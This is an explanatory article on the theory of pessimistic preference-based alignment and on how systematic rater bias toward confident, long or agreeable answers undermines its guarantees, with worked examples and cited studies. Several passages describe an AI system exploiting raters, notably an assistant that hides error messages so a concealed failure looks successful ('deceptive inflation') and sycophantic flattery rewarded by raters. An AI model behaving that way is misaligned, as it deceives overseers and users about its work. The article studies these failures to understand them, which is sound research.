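# Systematic rater error and pessimism in preference-based alignment

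## What does a pessimistic guarantee promise?

Preference-based alignment shapes an AI system's behaviour by training it on judgements of which outputs are better. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, which write text one fragment at a time. The judgements come from raters, who may be people or other AI models. Developers use these judgements in place of a definition of a good answer, which they find hard to write down.

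Such judgements can mislead training in two ways. If there are few of them, chance will make some bad answers look good. This statistical error shrinks as more judgements come in. Raters may also consistently favour certain answers, such as those that sound confident, and further judgements from the same raters repeat this systematic error. Pessimistic training methods limit the damage from statistical error. They score each candidate system by the lowest quality consistent with the judgements, then pick the candidate with the highest score. Researchers have proved guarantees for these methods under an assumption about how raters choose.

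### From comparisons to a reward

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers take a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of model answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Raters compare answers because choosing between two is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

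Each comparison yields a preference label. Liu and colleagues take their running example from a dataset called PRISM. It concerns a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a current source, and the rater preferred that answer. The label records this choice but not the reason for it, which may have been the name, the advice or the extra length.

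Turning such records into scores takes a model of how raters choose. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and sets

P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent. Raters in this model make mistakes, especially when two answers have similar rewards, but the answer with the higher reward is always more likely to win. The probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change them, and labels can determine rewards only relative to one another.

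Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable. In the theory, the language model is a policy π, a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Its value J(π) is the average reward of the answers it produces. Developers usually subtract a penalty from this value. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

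### How a pessimistic algorithm works

The guarantees discussed here concern offline learning, in which developers collect all the labels before training the policy. Developers can estimate a policy's value from a fixed dataset only if the dataset contains the kinds of action the policy would take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, present this requirement, called coverage, as central to the theory. Coverage is hard to achieve for language models because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to finite data tends to match the true reward on answers like those in its training data and to perform poorly on others.

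Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and training must settle on one. The reference policy gives answer A, whose reward is set to 0. Answer B is better, with a true reward of 0.8, and answer C is worse, with a true reward of −0.5. Raters have compared B with A 1,000 times and preferred B 690 times, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They have compared C with A only four times and happened to prefer C three times. An answer as poor as C has about a 15 per cent chance of winning at least three of four comparisons. With ten such answers, each compared four times, the chance that at least one does this well is above 80 per cent. A search for the highest score will tend to pick out an answer overrated in this way.

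Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that handles cases of this kind in four steps.

1. Compute the maximum-likelihood reward. Here it gives B a reward of 0.80 and C a reward of 1.10, the logarithm of three wins to one loss. A policy that trusted these numbers would choose C, the worst of the three answers.
2. Build a confidence set, which contains every reward function whose log-likelihood comes within a fixed margin of the maximum. With a margin of 2, the set keeps all reward functions that make the observed labels at least about one seventh as probable as the best fit does. B's reward then ranges from 0.66 to 0.94, and C's from −1.0 to 4.2.
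3. For each policy, find the reward function in the set that gives it the lowest value relative to the reference policy. The comparison with a reference is necessary because labels carry information about differences only.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

| Answer | True reward | Wins against A | Most likely reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | reference | 0 | 0 |
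| B | 0.8 | 690 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| C | −0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | −1.0 |

The procedure selects B. It would have selected B on the same labels even if C had really been worth 1.10, so its caution can miss a better answer. Four comparisons are too few to distinguish a good answer from a lucky one, and pessimism penalizes the answer with less data.

### The theorem

Zhan and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short. They need three assumptions. The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another must rise with the difference in true reward, written r*, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The class of reward functions that the algorithm searches must contain r*. And all rewards in that class must lie between 0 and some maximum. Let N be the number of labelled pairs, π̂ the policy that the algorithm returns, and π_target any policy that one would like to match.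 With a suitable margin for the confidence set, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c · C² · κ² · log(M/δ) / N )

Both values on the left use the true reward r*. On the right, c is a fixed constant, and M measures the richness of the class of reward functions, which is roughly how many distinguishable preference patterns it can produce. The factor κ is larger when the rewards of two answers can be far apart. Raters then choose the same answer almost every time, and it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from near-unanimous labels.

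C is the coverage coefficient. To define it, take any candidate reward function r and any pair of answers, and let d be the gap between the two answers under r* minus the gap under r. So d is the candidate's error on that pair. Then

C = the largest value, over all candidates r, of (average d over target–reference pairs) / √(average d² over labelled pairs),

or 0 if no candidate makes the ratio positive. A large C means that some reward function agrees closely with the truth on the labelled pairs and yet badly underrates the target policy. If a candidate agrees perfectly on the labelled pairs and still underrates the target, C is infinite and the bound is empty.

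The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of N, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. Offsetting a doubling of C also takes about four times as many.

The reason why coverage of the target is enough appears most plainly in a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, who treat the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Write W(π) for the worst-case value of a policy over the confidence set, and measure all values relative to the same reference. The shortfall splits into three parts:

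J(π_target) − J(π̂) = [J(π_target) − W(π_target)] + [W(π_target) − W(π̂)] + [W(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because the algorithm chose π̂ for having the highest worst case. The last bracket is never positive as long as the confidence set contains r*, since the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. The remaining bracket is the amount by which the worst case understates the target policy's value, which is small when the labels precisely determine the rewards of the answers the target would give.

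The main gain from pessimism is that the bound no longer includes errors about the learned policy's own answers. Xiong and colleagues show that the shortfall of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model also contains the model's overestimate of that policy's answers. They call this term hard to control because the reward errors and the policy both depend on the same dataset. In the invented case above, C's lucky wins produced the overestimate, which led to the choice of C.

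### What coverage allows and rules out

The theorem therefore compares the learned policy only with policies that the labelled answers represent well. If raters never saw an excellent kind of answer or anything like it, the theorem does not limit how far the learned policy falls below it. Zhan and colleagues prove that every method has this limitation. Let K be the largest ratio of how often the best policy produces an answer to how often that answer appears in the data. For every method, there is a case in which the expected shortfall is at least of the order of √((K − 1)/N) once N is large.

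The guarantee needs no coverage when the target is the reference policy itself, because the errors in the numerator cancel on average and C is 0. With high probability, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the reference. If developers use the policy that generated part of the labelled data as the reference, training should not produce a worse policy than that one. Xiong and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee for one version of their pessimistic algorithm, with the KL penalty included in the value.

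Coverage also depends more on the features of answers than on the answers themselves, as an example by Zhu and colleagues shows. Four answers have the features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the true weights on the three features are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The true rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and the fourth answer is best. Of the n labels in the dataset, all but one compare the first answer with the second. The remaining label compares the second answer with the third, and it wrongly favors the second with probability above 0.26. When it does, maximum likelihood puts a positive weight on the first feature, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks one of the two worst answers, whose true reward is at least 1 below that of the best.

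Extra comparisons between the first and second answers cannot fix this, because both have the first feature, which cancels out of their difference. Zhu and colleagues show that the average shortfall of the trusting policy stays at 0.1 or more however large n becomes, while that of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The data do cover the fourth answer, even though it appears in no comparison, because its reward depends only on the second feature, which the many comparisons of the first two answers measure.

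### Later results and practical versions

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a faster rate in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. When the KL penalty is part of the objective, a pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the data need to cover only the optimal policy. A coverage factor is unavoidable at this rate under the KL penalty. For penalties built from strongly convex functions, the same rate requires neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. These results apply to an easier target, because the shortfall counts the penalty as well as the reward, so the policy to match itself stays fairly near the reference.

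Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a related guarantee for rewards inferred from records of people's actions rather than from comparisons. It again requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), in its review of earlier work, still describes pessimism as crucial to offline learning.

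Large-scale training can only approximate the procedure in the theorem, so the exact guarantee doesn't carry over to large neural networks. Zhan and colleagues note that the final step, finding the policy with the best worst-case value, is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty term. Xiong and colleagues subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's score, and developers can use the adjusted score in standard reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues argue that even the ordinary penalty for leaving the reference policy is a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

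### Where the labels come from

Every guarantee for comparisons above assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward, with only random noise added. Zhan and colleagues state this as their opening assumption, Zhao and colleagues adopt the Bradley–Terry model for their preference labels, and Zhu and colleagues define the "ground-truth reward" as the one the human provides. The proofs need this assumption at one step, to show that the confidence set contains r* with high probability.

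In the invented case, answer B won 690 comparisons because it was better. If B had instead been false but confidently worded, and raters had preferred it for its tone, the same 690 wins would have produced the same narrow range around 0.80, and the algorithm would still have chosen B. In the theorem, J is a policy's value under whatever reward generated the labels. Developers have to assume that this matches the policy's value by the standard they care about, such as correctness, because they cannot test it with comparisons from the same raters.

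## What happens to the guarantee when raters err in a consistent direction?

When raters err in a consistent direction, the theorem can still hold for the reward their choices reveal, but the shortfall in the reward developers want also depends on the raters' errors.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose raters compare the same two answers many times, and undistorted judgement would pick the first answer with probability p. Individual raters may be somewhat more or less likely to pick it, but if these differences average zero, the first answer's share of the votes approaches p as labels accumulate. If instead a fraction f of the labels comes from raters who pick the first answer with probability p + δ, and the other raters still average p, the share approaches p + fδ. Collecting more labels does not remove the extra fδ.

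Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this model to ask whether stressful working conditions could shift raters' preferences. They hypothesize this shift but do not measure it. The arithmetic is the same for any cause, and it applies even when raters work independently.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make correlated errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the estimate less precise, so a correctly computed interval should be wider, but the average shift remains fδ.

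### Splitting the true shortfall

Each answer y to a prompt x has two scores. The true reward r* measures what developers want, such as correctness. The label reward r̃ is the score that raters' choices reveal, which a reward model would learn from unlimited labels. The rater bias b is the difference between them:

r̃(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(x, y)

For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true reward of its answers, J̃(π) their average label reward and bias(π) their average rater bias. Then J̃(π) = J(π) + bias(π), and so J(π) = J̃(π) − bias(π). Applying this to the target policy and to the learned policy π̂, and subtracting, gives

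J(π_target) − J(π̂) = [J̃(π_target) − J̃(π̂)] + bias(π̂) − bias(π_target)

The left side is the true shortfall. The bracket on the right is the shortfall in label reward, the only part that pessimism limits. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) assumes, like the earlier proofs, that r* generates the labels, but biased raters' choices reflect r̃ instead. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with r̃, and the algorithm's class of reward functions contains r̃, the bound on the bracket still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

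Neither bias term contains N, because a given policy's average bias is the same after ten labels as after ten million. More labels can change which policy the algorithm returns, and therefore bias(π̂), but the procedure does not systematically reduce this term. If b lies between −β and β for every answer, the two terms together add at most 2β to the shortfall, but developers can use this bound only if they know β.

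The main benefit of pessimism was that it removed errors about the learned policy's own answers from the bound. Rater bias brings such errors back through the term bias(π̂). It also weakens the assurance that training will not produce a policy worse than the reference. With high probability, the learned policy's label reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, but its true reward can be lower than the reference's by as much as bias(π̂) − bias(reference).

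*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the bias that arises when raters see only part of what a system did. In its example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A rater who takes the absence of errors as a sign of success will score a concealed failure highly. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, RLHF favours the policies whose behaviour looks best to the rater.

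Lang and colleagues also split the bias on each output into an overestimation error and an underestimation error, the positive and negative parts of b. In the limit, π̂ is the policy with the highest label reward. If the target is the policy with the highest true reward, the bracket in the decomposition is zero or negative, so bias(π̂) must exceed bias(π_target) by at least the true shortfall. Any loss of true reward therefore comes with more overestimation than the target has, less underestimation, or both. They call an increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call it overjustification when a policy gives up true reward to reduce underestimation, as when an assistant clutters its output with verbose logs.

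### A persuasive wrong answer

In a hypothetical case, raters compare two answers. Answer A is correct, with a true reward of 1 and no bias. Answer B is wrong but persuasive, with a true reward of 0 and a bias of 1.5. The label reward is the true reward plus the bias, so it is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Raters therefore prefer B with probability σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, whereas unbiased raters would prefer it with probability σ(−1), or 27 per cent.

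An algorithm estimates B's advantage over A as the log odds that raters prefer B, with a standard error of about 1/√(n × 0.62 × 0.38) after n comparisons. The intervals below assume that the observed share of votes for B equals the expected 62 per cent. A pessimistic algorithm with A as its reference chooses B only if the lower end of the interval is above zero. The last column gives the chance that it chooses B when the votes vary at random around 62 per cent.

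| Comparisons | 95% interval for B's advantage | Choice | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.78 to 1.78 | A | about 6% |
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 | B | about 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | B | nearly 100% |

With 10 comparisons, the algorithm usually keeps the correct answer because it has too little data to justify a change. With 100 it usually switches to the wrong answer, and with 10,000 it almost always does. The average true reward of its choice falls from about 0.94 with 10 comparisons to about 0.3 with 100 and nearly 0 with 10,000.

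In the decomposition, when the algorithm picks B and the target is A, the shortfall in label reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, because these raters score B higher. The bias terms add 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, so the total true reward lost is 1.

The true advantage of B over A is −1, but none of the three intervals contains it, and the widest stops at −0.78. The proof that pessimism works requires the worst case over the confidence set to be no higher than the learned policy's value. After 100 comparisons, the worst case for B is 0.10, so this condition fails. With a wider interval, the algorithm would keep A for longer, but developers would need some idea of the size of the bias to know how wide to make it.

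Methods for corrupted data give guarantees that depend on how many labels the bias has changed. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an attacker alter a fraction ε of the labelled pairs, while the remaining labels follow r*. The algorithm, which must be given ε, estimates the reward from the best-fitting 1 − ε of the data and then applies pessimism. The bounds on the shortfall include a term that grows with ε, in one case in proportion to √ε, and more data does not remove it.

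An attacker would have to change at least 35 of every 100 labels on this pair to raise the preference for B from 27 to 62 per cent. If the algorithm saw only this pair, trimming would increase the error, because the algorithm would first discard the votes for A, which are in the minority and fit worst.

### Biases that leave the best answer in place

A bias does no harm if it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Labels depend only on differences in reward, so they stay the same if raters score every answer 2 points too high. The shift can vary from prompt to prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. In the decomposition, both policies face the same prompts and so have the same average bias, and the two terms cancel. Raters can therefore be equally generous to all answers about cooking without doing harm, but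 a preference for long answers is harmful because answers to the same prompt differ in length.

Inattention can do harm even when it preserves the ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who don't notice everything that matters. The log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the gap in true reward, β is an attention multiplier and η is a default tendency unrelated to the gap, such as a preference for a familiar format. If η is zero and β is the same for all comparisons, the fitted reward converges to β times the true reward, so the ranking is correct but the gaps are too small.

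Smaller gaps take more labels to detect, and the number needed grows roughly as 1/β². Suppose one answer is better than another by 1, and a developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of picking the wrong one, whichever answer is better. Under Xing's lower bound, any method needs at least 4 labels if β is 1 and more than 320 if β is 0.1, where raters pick the better answer only 52.5 per cent of the time. Smaller gaps also carry less weight against a KL penalty, so the trained policy stays closer to the reference.

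### Ratings and preferences under order-preserving bias

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyse a broader class of biases that keep the ranking intact. They compare asking raters to score each answer on an absolute scale with asking them which of two answers is better. An established model of ratings adds an unknown bias and random noise to the true reward, as in r̃ = r* + b above. Ji and colleagues reject this model because a large enough bias can make a worse answer look best, and then no amount of data is enough to identify the right choice.

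In their model, a rating is h(r, ε), where r is the true reward, ε is random noise and h is an unknown function. The average rating for a given true reward is h̄(r). Their monotonicity condition requires h̄ to be strictly increasing, so a better answer always gets a higher average rating. They argue that a real rater, though biased, should still identify the best option on average. Their main example is h̄(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1, which models raters who mark poor answers down more harshly than good ones.

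The condition excludes raters who favor a wrong answer because it is persuasive. In the model of Ji and colleagues, the average rating depends only on the true reward, so two equally correct answers receive the same average rating even if one is more persuasive. Their results therefore show the effect of a relatively mild kind of bias.

Consistent rater error can slow learning even when the data cover every possible answer. For an algorithm that averages the ratings, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the highest result, Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the expected shortfall is of the order of h̄⁻¹(√(V/n)), where V bounds the variance of the ratings and n is their number. The penalty does not change this result.

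For h̄(r) = r², the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with 4 times at the usual 1/√n rate. This happens because squaring pushes low rewards closer together. True rewards of 0 and 0.1 become average ratings of 0 and 0.01, a difference that random noise easily hides. The shortfall still goes to zero eventually, but it may not if the bias changes the order of answers.

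Ji and colleagues also prove that a shortfall can stay constant however many ratings there are, but for a different reason. This happens when the data cover only the best policy's answers and the noise has heavier tails than the algorithm is designed for. Some rarely rated answers then get extreme scores by chance, and a penalty based only on the variance is too small to offset them. If the algorithm is given the shape of the noise, the shortfall shrinks as ratings are added.

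In this analysis, preferences look better than ratings as long as raters' comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. The shortfall of a pessimistic algorithm then shrinks as 1/√n. The advantage disappears when Ji and colleagues give the preference model the same bias as the ratings, by replacing r with h̄(r) in the Bradley–Terry formula. With two possible answers, equal bias in both kinds of feedback and average ratings between 0 and 1, ratings need fewer samples than preferences whenever the variance of the rating noise is at most 4, which means a standard deviation of up to twice the length of the scale.

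They conclude that preferences probably work well in practice because people are less biased when comparing than when rating. They cite studies in which people compared small sets of items fairly accurately, but their own work is theoretical and doesn't measure bias in either kind of feedback. Developers could also find preferences useful for other reasons, such as being easier to collect. The theorems show that asking for comparisons does not in itself protect against bias.

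Even an order-preserving bias can change which policy looks best. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the label reward is h̄(r) = r². One policy's answers have true rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and another's have 0.9 and 0. The first policy has the higher average true reward (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average label reward (0.405 against 0.25). The results of Ji and colleagues avoid this problem because their policies can choose the best answer to each prompt separately. A language model that gets better at one kind of prompt at the expense of another may not be able to do this.

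### What the fitted reward converges to

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the true reward plus a constant when raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. When raters are biased, the result depends on whether a single score for each answer can still account for all their choices.

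If each answer carries its own fixed bias b, raters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for the reward r* + b, and Xing proves that the fitted reward represents r* + b. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the related point that when raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, a well-specified reward model fitted to unlimited data also favours them. A statistical check would find no flaw in the fit, because the model describes the raters correctly.

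The label reward also depends on who the raters are. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialized questions and prefer the jargon-heavy answers they receive. Laypeople ask other questions and might prefer plainer answers. If users rate the answers to their own prompts, a reward model can attribute the experts' preference to the jargon itself rather than to their background.

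No single score can account for the choices when attention varies between comparisons. Xing proves that a score exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of answers. For example, if the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C, they must be 3 for A over C. Where this fails, developers can still fit a reward model, but for weak preferences it is approximately a weighted average whose weights depend on how often raters compared each pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward depends on the sampling distribution whenever the model can't capture the preferences exactly.

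Xing gives an example in which the majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the fitted ranking is still wrong. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either. At one strength of preference that Xing checks, they choose A over B and A over C 60 per cent of the time each, and B over C 88 per cent of the time.

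Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times. A then wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128. The Bradley–Terry fit matches each answer's total wins, so when every pair is compared equally often, the answer with more wins gets the higher reward. B therefore ranks above A, although raters prefer A in direct comparisons of the two. Without the comparisons of B with C, the fit would have ranked A first.

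Zhan and colleagues assume that the class of reward functions contains the one that generated the labels. In cases like this, no such function exists, so their theorem no longer limits even the shortfall in label reward. Collecting more comparisons of one pair can also change the reward the model converges to.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no single score can represent made up 4.2 per cent of their weighted sum of squares. Votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model gave 2.5 per cent on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 simulations reached the observed value.

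The test detects a small inconsistency, but the evidence for it weakens when ties count as half a win (p = 0.06). Xing notes that the inconsistency could also arise from pooling different prompts and voters. This kind of test can't detect a bias like the one toward the persuasive answer B, because a single score can fit that bias perfectly.

A model of the rater that is only slightly wrong about their choices can also produce a large error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that this can happen with arbitrarily small model errors when a system infers a reward from human demonstrations. Under a further condition on human behaviour, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error.

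In the Bradley–Terry model, a consistent rater error has a larger effect when the choice is already one-sided. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift from 50 to 53 per cent raises the fitted gap between two answers by about 0.12. By the same formula, a shift from 95 to 98 per cent raises it by about 0.95.

A richer reward model does not solve the problem. Xing proves that, for any candidate set of true rewards, some pattern of default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. For example, raters would choose B 62 per cent of the time if B had a true advantage of 0.5 and they had no bias, or if B had a true disadvantage of 1 and they had a bias of 1.5 towards it. More labels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases.

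Other measurements of the rater, such as response time, can add information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the correct answer was known. The people differed by a factor of six in how strongly the true gap in closeness affected their choices. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but response time carried some, falling from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response time can therefore help distinguish close calls from easy ones, but it would not expose a rater who quickly and confidently prefers a persuasive wrong answer.

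## How often do raters err, and in which directions?

Researchers need an outside reference, such as expert checks of each answer or deliberately planted errors, to measure rater bias and distinguish it from random mistakes. Suppose 20 per cent of answers contain a factual error and raters misjudge one answer in ten at random. They correctly flag 18 per cent of all answers and wrongly flag another 8 per cent, so they report errors in 26 per cent. Random mistakes make a fairly rare error look more common than it is, so raters who report far fewer errors than the reference are probably leaning towards acceptance.

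### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a bias of this kind. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to sound cautious or authoritative. Paid online raters marked the answers for factual errors and for inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article reported. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out answers where the model refused the request.

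| Tone of answer | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the authors found the most. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found many of these errors.

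Hosking and colleagues' sample has roughly 60 answers per instruction, so each of their percentages is uncertain by about 5 points. They also caution that their own judgements aren't strictly unbiased. The 16-point gap for ordinary answers is still too wide to be chance, although part of it may come from combining votes. They generally took the most common verdict among four raters, and voting can hide errors that most raters miss. If each of five raters independently notices 30 per cent of errors, a majority of them notices only 16 per cent.

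Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but it is unclear which causes which. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to mark errors and another to score overall quality. Refusals lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Preference labels based on overall quality may therefore carry little information about correctness, even when raters can recognise errors.

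### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. But *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating legal work, notes that good legal answers often need more words to cover edge cases and nuances. A raw preference for length therefore reflects both bias and sound judgement.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided. Averaged across the five features, people slightly preferred the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and being chosen). They chose the flattering answer about half the time.

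Their results for lists and jargon show why the controlled test matters. In a sample of 2,500 existing preference labels, people chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5 per cent of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4 per cent of the time. In the controlled pairs, the preference for lists was stronger, but the preference for jargon was weaker. Raters may have seemed to favour jargon in the existing labels partly because it came with other qualities they wanted.

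The evidence that formatting sways people is mixed. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs and chose the version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in 57 per cent of their 60 verdicts. A result this close to half could be due to chance. Some preference for clear formatting is also legitimate, since it can make an answer easier to read.

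### Agreement with the user

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether raters reward it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in new data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same training data.

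Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. An effect of this size could reverse a choice between two answers of similar quality, but rarely one between a good answer and a poor one.

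This analysis doesn't show that raters were wrong, because a user's view may be correct. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In one check, the grader matched the majority of human labels on 92 per cent of 299 examples. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

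The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In many pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is appropriate, since agreeing with a valid factual claim is correct. The clearest sign of error is in Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

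Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally prefer agreement. They suggest that the raters' role matters. Voters in Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they personally like, while the HH-RLHF raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 per cent in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 per cent in HH-RLHF. A developer therefore can't estimate the bias in one set of labels from another.

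Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions, pairing an answer that endorsed each one with an answer that corrected it and explained why. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 generated endorsements for each misconception.

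### Missed errors in code and other work

Reviewers can also miss errors when they have plenty of time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT as they reviewed code in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

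Language models trained or prompted to criticise code caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though contractors had to check that a model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which put the models at a disadvantage. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' misses mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". People found planted bugs harder to spot than natural ones that raters had already caught, so the results may exaggerate how often reviewers miss everyday errors.

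In coding help, too, people can prefer an appealing answer despite its errors. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

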